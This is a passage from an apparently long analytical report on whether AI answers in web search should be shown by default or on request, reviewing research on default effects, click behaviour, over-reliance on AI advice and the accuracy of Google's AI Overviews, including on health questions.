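The other disadvantage of waiting is that some people never ask. Kagi said on its feedback forum that many of its users, some of them very tech-savvy, had never noticed the Quick Answer link. It added that the people who would benefit most from the feature would probably not know it exists, and that ignoring clear uses for summaries would be "borderline irresponsible". Kagi's customers care enough about search to pay for it, so if they miss the link, the patient with the ferritin result could easily miss it too. Kagi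 nevertheless said it would roll back some of its automatic answers while it worked out a better design.

People who don't know about a feature don't always lose by missing it. A reporter for 404 Media who had happily switched to Kagi learned of its AI tools only when writing an article about it, and was thankful that Kagi had kept them out of the search results. Still, some people would want the answers if they knew about them. Kagi plans to ask new users about this when they join, which would reach even those who never open the settings. Google would find this harder to copy, because many people search from a browser's address bar without setting anything up.

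## How much the default decides who sees AI answers

Both safety cases assume that the default largely determines who sees AI answers. If few people would ask for an AI answer, an opt-in rule spares many people its errors but also keeps a plain answer from many who could use one. If nearly everyone would ask, the choice of rule hardly matters. Google began showing AI Overviews by default in May 2024, when the feature left Search Labs, but it does not seem to have published how many people had opted in before then. Any estimate therefore has to draw on research about other defaults and on how people use AI features that need a click.

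### Why people keep a default

Effort is one of three explanations researchers usually give for why people keep defaults. Changing a default means finding the setting, understanding it and sometimes changing it again later. *Imposing AI* (2025), a survey of how apps push AI features, notes that many apps let users refuse a feature only temporarily. It also reports that the exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments on workouts without a way to turn them off.

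People may also read a default as a recommendation. The patient with the ferritin result may take an overview at the top of the page as Google's best answer, while a button marked "Assist" is a much weaker endorsement. Finally, people use the default as a reference point for judging other options, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size. Someone used to overviews would feel the loss of a quick answer, while someone used to links might think first about the new risk of a wrong answer.

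An off switch only reduces the effort of opting out of AI answers. A search engine that adds one still appears to recommend the answers it shows, and its users still start from a page that includes them.

### Organ donors, pensions and publication bias

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors, and when people had to choose without a default, 79% said yes. The opt-in rule had evidently held back people who were willing. Across European countries, the share of people registered or presumed to be donors ranged from about 4% in Denmark, under an opt-in rule, to nearly 100% in Austria, under an opt-out rule. Actual donations differed far less, since a transplant also depends on families and hospitals.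 Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised donations by about 16%.

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Under the new rule, 86% of new employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had had longer to sign up. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution of 3% of pay and its default fund, a combination that hardly any earlier employee had picked.

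*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share choosing an option from 50% to 75%. Results varied a lot, and in two studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Effects were larger for consumer choices and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

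These averages may be too high, because journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is set up without removing any options. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with defaults among the strongest nudges. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data. Adjusting for missing unfavourable results cut the average to 0.04, which is hard to tell from zero. The estimate for the group of nudges that includes defaults was somewhat higher, but too uncertain to settle whether there was an effect.

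Defaults do affect what people choose. Madrian and Shea worked from a company's own pension records, and the 37-point gap they found is too large to blame on selective publishing. But the average effect across such different studies is a poor guide to what a default would do on a search page, where people choose many times a day and see the result at once.

### An experiment with default search engines

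The closest evidence comes from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, who changed people's default search engine and watched what they did. In spring 2024 they recruited American adults who searched on a desktop or laptop, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of them Google users. Allcott and colleagues assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

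| Group | What the researchers did | Share of searches on Bing late in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | About 40% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | 22% |

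People in the Active Choice group had to choose between search engines and had help carrying out their choice. Almost all of them kept Google. This shows what they preferred given what they knew, so inertia wasn't what stopped them from using Bing.

The Default Change group shows how long a default can last without that kind of support. About 81% accepted the $10. Among those who switched, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months, although the payment had ended on the second day and switching back took about a minute. When asked why, 42% of those who had stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble, and 38% said they preferred it.

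That last answer points to a third influence, experience. People in the Switch Bonus group had to choose again after two weeks, so they could not stay with Bing just by forgetting to switch back. A third of those whom the $10 offer had persuaded to switch still chose Bing. Their ratings of its quality had risen, and two thirds of those who stayed and answered the exit survey said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users had not tried Bing, so any preference they had for Google was uninformed.

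Inattention does not explain the whole gap between 40% and 22%, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Allcott and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences. They estimated that the effort of switching was worth less than a cent per two weeks, and that 34% of users never reconsider their default (with a plausible range from 20% to 41%), while the others reconsider fairly often.

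For some of the people paid to use Bing, the experiment's extension also secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the worst first. They rated Bing lower, but their use of it fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. The true fall could have been as large as 9 points. If people respond this weakly to worse results that they notice, a company can't count on them to abandon a default-on answer feature because of errors they mostly don't notice.

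Participants were paid survey-takers who were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and they did not use phones in the experiment. Microsoft supplied Bing data, three authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation. The larger problem with applying the results here is that a search engine is a whole product, while an AI answer is one part of a page that people came to for other reasons.

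### From search engines to AI answers

The model is still useful for thinking about exposure. Let φ be the share of people who never reconsider a default, and q the share of everyone else who would choose AI answers. Under an opt-in rule, (1 − φ) × q of users see the answers. If the answers are on by default and users can switch them off, the people who never reconsider see them too, and the share is φ + (1 − φ) × q. The difference is φ, however popular the answers are.

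Taking Allcott and colleagues' 34% for φ, and inventing three values for q:

| Attentive users who would choose AI answers | Share exposed, default-on with an off switch | Share exposed, opt-in | Fall in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 13% | 72% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| 90% | 93% | 59% | 36% |

In practice q also depends on the default. The Google users who had to choose without having tried Bing rarely picked it. People who have never seen an AI answer may undervalue it in the same way, or may not know it exists, like the Kagi subscribers who never noticed Quick Answer. If so, opt-in exposure would be lower than the table suggests.

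A button beside each question could push exposure up again, because people don't need to remember a setting. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six hard questions about details in films and could ask an AI for advice on each. On average, they asked on 5.27 of the six (88%), or 4.53 (76%) when a wrong answer cost them money. Having to click therefore reduced exposure by only about an eighth to a quarter, compared with showing the advice every time. But the questions were chosen to be difficult, and each one came with an offer of help.

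Google's AI Mode suggests a much bigger drop. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode, which people normally have to click to open, accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data. Similarweb's July figure for AI Overviews was 43%, over six times as high. The comparison is rough because AI Mode is a different product, people need it less when an overview has already answered them, and overviews themselves send people there, according to the article's headline.

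Counting people instead of searches makes the gap look smaller. In June 2026, AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over a billion, according to Android Authority's *Google will let websites opt out of AI Overviews*. Someone who clicks once in a month counts as a monthly user, so the number of searches is the better measure for estimating harm.

These figures are consistent with a fall in exposure of about 12% to about 84%. For ordinary searching, the higher end seems more likely, since most searches are quick and few people would press an extra button each time. Exposure would probably fall even further if people had to find the feature in a settings menu.

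How a company asks also matters. Allcott and colleagues' model predicts that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 points, while making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39. They also simulated a compromise in which everyone starts with Bing and has to choose some time later. This cut Google's share by 15 points and left consumers about as well off as before. A search engine could do the same with AI answers by showing them for two weeks and then asking users whether to keep them. People would choose with some experience, but they would all have been exposed to errors first, which an opt-in rule tries to avoid.

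### How often overviews appear

Exposure also depends on the trigger, and published figures for how often AI Overviews appear differ widely:

| Date | Sample | Searches or keywords with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Semrush, tracked keywords | 6.5% |
| March 2025 | Semrush, US desktop queries | 13.1% |
| March 2025 | Pew Research Center, searches by a panel of US adults | 18% |
| July 2025 | Semrush, tracked keywords | Nearly 25% |
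| November 2025 | Semrush, tracked keywords | 15.7% |
| Early 2026 | Participants in a US field experiment | About 41% |
| July 2026 | Similarweb | 43% |
| July 2026 | Semrush | 48% |

Much of the variation is real change. In Semrush's data, the share almost quadrupled in the first half of 2025 and then fell by more than a third. But the two figures for March 2025 differ even though they cover the same month. Semrush's 13.1%, published in MarTech's *Semrush AI Overviews study*, comes from a database of queries, while the 18% reported by Fortune (2025) comes from searches made by people on Pew's panel.

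A panel records the long and odd queries that people type, while a database built from a list of tracked keywords is likely to miss them. Those queries are more likely to bring up an overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, found that overviews were more common for longer queries, queries that began with a question word, and queries with both a noun and a verb. "Is ferritin of 14 low" fits that description better than "ferritin" does.

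The figure for early 2026 comes from the experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), in which a browser extension hid overviews from some participants. According to a marketing company's blog post, *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, overviews appeared on roughly 41% of queries in a study that logged 68,089 searches. The commercial counts from July are similar, so the sources differ less than they did in 2025.

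These figures are shares of searches, but nearly every regular Google user sees overviews. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment made about 11 searches a day. Someone who searches that often would see between four and five overviews a day at Similarweb's rate, and about two at Pew's rate from the year before.

How often overviews appear also depends heavily on the subject of the search. In an older count, the search analytics firm Ahrefs found them on 43% of health searches but only 7.9% of local searches and 3.2% of shopping searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors* cites a 2025 audit that found them on 84% of results pages about baby care and pregnancy. People with medical questions therefore see overviews more often than an overall average suggests, and wrong answers can do them more harm.

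Google can also alter exposure overnight without changing the default. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that, in the company's daily tracking of searches for brand names, Overviews appeared on about 27% of searches for most of September 2026. The share jumped to 90.5% on September 27 and stayed above 80%. This is one vendor's sample, and searches for brand names are rarely dangerous. But if Google did the same for searches about medicines, exposure would triple without any change to users' settings.

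### Websites that could leave

Since August 31, 2026, Google has let every site withdraw from its generative features without losing its place in ordinary results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examines which website owners used this option in the first eleven weeks.

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in Google's top ten but no longer appeared among the sources of overviews. Liu focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages), including about 14,600 that had barred Google from training its Gemini models on their pages. Using archived results pages for 129,000 search terms, Liu compared these sites with 180,000 that blocked no AI crawlers.

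Almost no sites withdrew. One week after the change, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites that had enough citations to track. By mid-November, the share of sites without citations had not risen among large or small sites. Liu also compared each site's citations on the same search term before and after the change. The typical site that had refused Gemini training gained 1.1 percentage points in its citation rate relative to non-blocking sites, from a base of 43%, whereas withdrawals would have lowered the rate. The gain may mean little, since it shrinks to a statistically insignificant 0.3 points if these sites were already on a rising trend.

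Of the 423 blocking sites that Liu could follow individually into November, only Reuters had dropped to zero citations in overviews. Overviews cited it on half of the pages where it ranked in September, but on none of 108 in November. Reuters has not said whether it opted out. The only site owner to confirm using the setting is Zyppy, a small firm that advises websites on search rankings. It opted out for four weeks as a test and then returned.

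Inertia is a weak explanation for why sites that had already acted against AI stayed in AI Overviews. About 5,400 of those that refused Gemini training had written the rule themselves, and they showed no sign of leaving either. The other 9,200 used a one-click option from the internet company Cloudflare, which is weaker evidence of a considered decision. Liu also found that at least 38% of the heavily cited sites that now block OpenAI's training crawler had done so within 30 days of being able to. If many sites had wanted to leave AI Overviews as much as these wanted to block the crawler, some would very probably have left by mid-November.

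Interest is a more plausible explanation, but owners may stay without liking AI Overviews. A site that leaves loses the clicks from its citations, and a competitor takes its place in the answer. Publishers might be better off if they all left, but each would lose by being the only one to leave. Some may be waiting for others to go first. Google also reportedly pays about a hundred publishers when their material contributes to an AI answer. Liu's tests cannot separate these reasons.

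Unlike a site owner who opts out, a patient who turns off overviews loses a summary but gives nothing to a competitor. Site owners also monitor their traffic and read trade news about Google's controls as part of their work, while most searchers do neither. 13% of American adults told DuckDuckGo that they had turned off AI features in search or a browser. That figure is a better guide to how many searchers would turn AI answers off than the near-zero rate for websites, but neither figure measures how many people would opt in.

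### The missing trial

No published study seems to have randomly given some people an AI answer by default and others the same answer behind a button, though several come close. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the public registration of their experiment, describes dividing about 1,500 people among ordinary overviews, hidden overviews and AI Mode. People whose overviews were hidden had no way to ask for them, so the experiment compares answers shown by default with no answers.

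*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) varied whether about 2,000 participants saw a summary and whether it appeared at the top or middle of the page. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) compared a search page without a summary to one that showed about half of the summary and let readers expand the rest. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) did include an experiment in which people had to ask for help, but the help was a second opinion on advice from an AI.

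Marcoccia and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. Participants had to request the AI's advice in one study, and it appeared automatically in the next, which was otherwise identical. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so differences between them could come from who took part. All participants also answered film questions that the researchers had picked because the AI got them wrong.

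A proper trial would need three groups, with answers shown automatically, behind a button or not at all. It would have to run for months, because Allcott and colleagues' participants were still returning to Google weeks after the switch. It should measure how many people see an answer and what they believe afterwards, on questions where the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist already offers all three settings, so the company could run the trial by assigning new visitors one at random.

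## Whether people check answers they did not seek

Someone who reads an AI Overview can check it by opening a linked page, reading the ordinary results underneath or searching again. The fewer people do this, the more harm wrong overviews can cause. If the patient with the ferritin result checks a wrong overview, the mistake wastes a few minutes; otherwise, the patient may put off seeing a doctor because of it. Researchers have mostly studied checking indirectly, by counting clicks, which are an ambiguous measure of it.

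### Two weeks without overviews

The best evidence on clicks comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 396 people in the control group searched as usual. For another 374, a browser extension removed each overview as the page loaded and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode. Each person took part for two weeks. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

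Agarwal and Sen published a draft in April and revised it in June. Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, gives the revised percentages, and PPC Land reported the rates behind them. The results barely changed:

| Searches that triggered an overview | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search (excluding ads), overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
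| Clicks to websites per search (excluding ads), overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks caused by overviews | 38% | 39.8% |
| Searches with no such click, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Searches with no such click, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Rise in searches with no click caused by overviews | 33% | 34.5% |

On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should have if the extension changed nothing else. They also made about the same number of searches and clicked on about the same number of ads. After the two weeks, around 60% of participants kept the extension. Agarwal and Sen then swapped the groups, and again people clicked more when they saw no overviews.

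Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Hiding these top overviews raised clicks by 88%, while hiding lower ones made no difference. But Google chose the positions, so the lower overviews may have answered different kinds of questions.

In the April draft, hiding overviews added 0.32 clicks per search for people over 37, the median age, and 0.18 for younger people. It added 0.28 for people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 for others. People comfortable with AI clicked about as often as everyone else when overviews were hidden but less often when overviews were shown, so they seem more willing to let an overview replace a visit to a website. These differences are tentative because Agarwal and Sen made five such comparisons, and neither difference would be statistically significant after a standard correction for that number.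 Trust in AI made no reliable difference.

Participants left the AI Mode group much faster than the other two groups. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain links. Those who stayed clicked on 0.36 websites per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and rated Google more than a point lower out of five for satisfaction and quality of information. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, so the original group's average opinion may have been even worse. But the extension imposed AI Mode on every search, even when somebody only wanted to reach their bank's website, so the low ratings are poor evidence about people who choose AI Mode for themselves.

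Hiding overviews, by contrast, had no measurable effect on satisfaction. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This counts against Google's claim that overviews make people more satisfied with Search. Agarwal told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that people might have forgotten small gains in convenience by the time they answered the survey. But the same survey detected the drop in the AI Mode group, so it would probably have detected a large benefit from overviews too.

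### What a missing click can mean

Even with overviews hidden, 54% of these searches ended without a visit to another website. Showing the overview raised the share to 73%, so overviews replaced a visit in roughly one search in five. The click records don't show how often this helped. Some people will have got a correct answer and saved time, while others will have accepted a wrong or incomplete answer that a website might have corrected.

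Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, describe users as "content with the answers on Google's own page". Their survey only weakly supports this, because people were just as content without those answers. Someone who has accepted a wrong answer may also be content with it. Agarwal and Sen registered clicks, time, scrolling and opinions of Search as their outcomes in advance. They did not test whether participants ended up with the right answer, so overviews could have left people better or worse informed.

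A click also doesn't always mean that someone is checking the overview. Links inside overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen, and someone who opens an ordinary result below an overview may have skipped the overview. In the experiment, visits lasted about as long in both groups, and people were equally likely to go straight back to the results, although Google says that overviews lead to higher-quality visits. By these measures, the visits that overviews replaced were about as useful as the others.

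People could also have checked by searching again. Readers of The Washington Post searched again more often when they saw AI answers, but Google users in this experiment searched no more with overviews than without them.

### The Pew panel

Pew Research Center's earlier observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, covers 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was an overview, they clicked on a source it cited in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. The click rates are lower than in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, probably in part because Pew counted only the next page that a person opened.

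These figures can't show that overviews caused the difference. Google decides which searches get an overview, and it may choose searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained after Pew's researchers adjusted for the length and wording of queries and for each person's habits, but they could not adjust for other factors, such as how simple the question was. They also collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may have counted some overviews that people never saw. PPC Land reported that Google objected to the study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

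Agarwal and Sen's control group provides a rough check on how much it matters that Google chooses which searches get an overview. In the April draft, people in that group clicked 0.38 times per search on pages with an overview and 0.63 times on pages without one, or 40% less. Hiding overviews at random showed almost the same difference, 38%. Simply comparing pages with and without overviews therefore seems to come close to the true effect on clicks, at least for these users in early 2026.

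### Summaries change opinions

If people compared a summary with the results below it, a one-sided summary should have little effect on them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* tested this with 2,004 American adults, who looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

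Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Both shifts were nearly 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Summaries of harms also lowered people's intention to use the product by 0.21 standard deviations and shifted their views on regulation by 0.23. The effects of benefit summaries on those two outcomes were small enough to be due to chance.

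A summary's position mattered less than its content. A summary of harms moved attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations when it was at the top instead of in the middle. For a summary of benefits, the further shift was 0.10, which could have been due to chance. Position had no reliable effect on intentions or views on regulation.

These effects are modest, but they followed a single look at a page, and everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them. People evidently did not weigh all twelve results equally when a summary covered four of them. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, which would include many patients with a first blood test. However, the links did not open, so participants could check a summary only against the short extracts on the page. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, and a balanced overview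 might shift opinions less.

When people have to press a button to get a summary, they usually see links first, and that order might help them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four Amazon products, varying which came first. They edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative. They estimated that a summary moved attitudes towards its own position by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but by only 0.4 when people had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

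This supports putting sources first, but everyone in the experiment had to go through the reviews, whereas users can press a button below a list of links without reading the links.

Wang and colleagues also found that people underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. The summary had more influence than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in under 16%. People may therefore underreport their reliance on AI answers in surveys.

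### Advice on request

Participants in these experiments could not ask for the summary, so evidence on whether having to ask reduces over-reliance (following wrong answers without checking them) has to come from research on other kinds of AI advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people who were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of questions. Each person worked with two of several versions of the system. In some, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In others, people saw it only after pressing a button, giving their own answer or waiting 30 seconds. One version had no AI.

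Researchers call designs that slow people down in this way "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples. The table combines the three slower versions:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Button, own answer first or wait |
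|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower versions cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion by a quarter, but people still did much worse on those questions than with no AI. Across all questions, people did no better with the slower versions than when the suggestion appeared at once, which implies that they gained slightly less from the AI when it was right.

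The result is weaker evidence for a button than it first appears. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three slower versions, but the groups were so small that a button could have worked less well than making people answer first. A person who never presses the button also can't follow the suggestion, so part of the fall from 64% to 48% may have come from fewer people seeing the advice rather than from more careful thought. Multiplying a lower exposure by this lower rate of following could therefore count the same people twice in an estimate of the harm from an opt-in design.

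If people ask for advice nearly every time they can, showing it by default and showing it on request should give similar results. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated their film-question study with the advice shown automatically, the results "largely replicated" those of the study in which people had to ask. In both studies, access to advice made people less willing to say that they did not know the answer, even when they could earn money by being right. A comparison between separate studies could have missed a modest benefit from having to ask.

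In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used a simulated assistant more when requests cost less. Those who asked for help also did worse once they no longer had the assistant. That may be because they had done less of the thinking themselves, or because the people who asked were the ones who found the puzzles hard.

A button could do more good if people used it only when they needed help. The trainee radiologists in *Upskilling or deskilling?* asked for the AI's opinion on 70% of chest X-rays, and asked less often about the most severe cases. Their errors did not differ significantly between cases where they asked and cases where they didn't, although the samples were small. Trainee radiologists also have some idea of when a case is too hard for them, whereas the patient with the ferritin result may not know whether the question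 is easy or hard.

### Thinking first, or pausing afterwards

Giving your own answer before seeing the AI's takes more effort than pressing a button to request it, but the AI still has a lot of influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average, their final assessments moved about halfway towards the AI's, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. This is not necessarily over-reliance, because the average of two good estimates is often better than either. But a patient reading an AI overview has only a guess to compare with it, and so has less reason to resist it.

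A system can also use a person's first answer to determine whether to offer advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people made a prediction, and the system then offered advice only when it estimated that the advice would improve that prediction. They were more accurate than people who received advice every time. Google's trigger works similarly but with less information, because it has no first answer from the patient.

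A pause can also help after people have seen the advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and making a decision. They relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. A ten-second delay before the recommendation, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help people with low trust. A search engine can't easily make people wait before they believe something, but it could show a medical answer a few seconds after the links, whether the answer appears by default or on request. No experiment described here tested this.

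### What friction costs

A click takes almost no time, and even a delay adds little. Someone who sees four or five overviews a day would wait less than a minute in total if each were delayed by ten seconds, and around two minutes if each were delayed by 30 seconds, as in the meal experiment. Many people would probably leave before 30 seconds were up.

It is harder to judge how much the slower versions reduce satisfaction. Participants in the meal experiment rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted them a little less and were a little less keen to use them often, but those differences could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the design users preferred could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

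Some people may also benefit more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoyed demanding thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, the slower versions cut the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first group improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

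Replacing overviews with a button might reduce users' satisfaction with Google only slightly, since people whose overviews Agarwal and Sen hid were as satisfied as everyone else. But most of them had not noticed that anything was missing, and a button would remind people of the answer they used to get without asking. In his interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested telling users that an overview is available and asking whether they want to see it. He and Sen have not tested this, and he doubted that Google would make overviews less prominent without regulation.

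## What wrong answers cost at the scale of search

If readers rarely check an overview, its mistakes go uncorrected, and the harm depends on how many there are and how serious they are. Researchers have counted mistakes by comparing an overview either with the pages it cites or with the right answer. The two methods can disagree, because an overview can match its sources and still be wrong, or be correct when the cited pages don't support it.

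### Claims that the cited pages do not support

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used an AI model, Grok 4.1, to split the overviews into separate factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them:

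| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The cited pages support it | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

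A claim may be true even if the cited sources don't support it. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, and the model could have learned this in training or from a page it did not cite. Sources can also support false claims. The overview about eating rocks drew on a real web page, but the page was satire.

The largest group of failures is claims that no cited page mentions, partly because of how the researchers collected the pages. They did not copy text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Live information caused a similar problem because weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers copied them, and only 48% of claims in the climate category passed. The true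 share is therefore probably between 5.3% and 11%, but that range leaves out about one fact in six, which the model missed when it split up the overviews and which nobody checked.

Outright contradictions, where Google cites a page that says the opposite of its overview, are rarer but more worrying. Someone who reads only the overview can't notice them.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of how well its claims were supported. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the sites on the first page of results, half of which were social media and video platforms. This advantage disappears at the top of the page, which is all that many people read. The first five results scored about the same as the overview's sources, and the first result scored slightly higher, at 0.78 compared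 with 0.74 on the same searches.

### How often overviews are wrong

In the best-known accuracy test, the AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test AI models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, overviews answered correctly 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

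Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reports. Google also pointed to problems with the benchmark, according to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*. This objection is partly reasonable, because if some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong, Oumi will have marked some correct overviews as errors. Trivia questions with one short answer are also a poor sample of what people search for. But the same benchmark showed Google's accuracy improving, and Google has not published a better test.

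Oumi also found that 56% of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. This figure is not directly comparable to the 11% from Xu and colleagues, because Oumi judged whole answers and they judged single claims. In an overview with 13 claims, any one of them could be unsupported, and 58% of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' study had at least one unsupported claim.

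News outlets multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's traffic. TechSpot arrived at more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, based on about 5 trillion searches a year and one error in ten. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* put the number in the tens of millions. TechSpot assumed that every search brings up an overview. An error rate of 9% and Similarweb's July estimate that 43% of searches show an overview give about 22 million an hour. Using the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches instead gives about 7 million. These are still very large numbers, but they are based on the assumption that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, and they count a wrong film date the same as a wrong dose.

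Health questions often need several pieces of advice, so a test with one right answer doesn't suit them well. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, over three days in September. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. For each question, physicians had listed things a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. The AI model GPT-4.1 checked each overview against its list. On a sample of earlier gradings, it had agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

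| What the test measured | Overviews scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Made a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had listed | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Referred people to care with the right urgency in emergencies | 413 | 94.9% |

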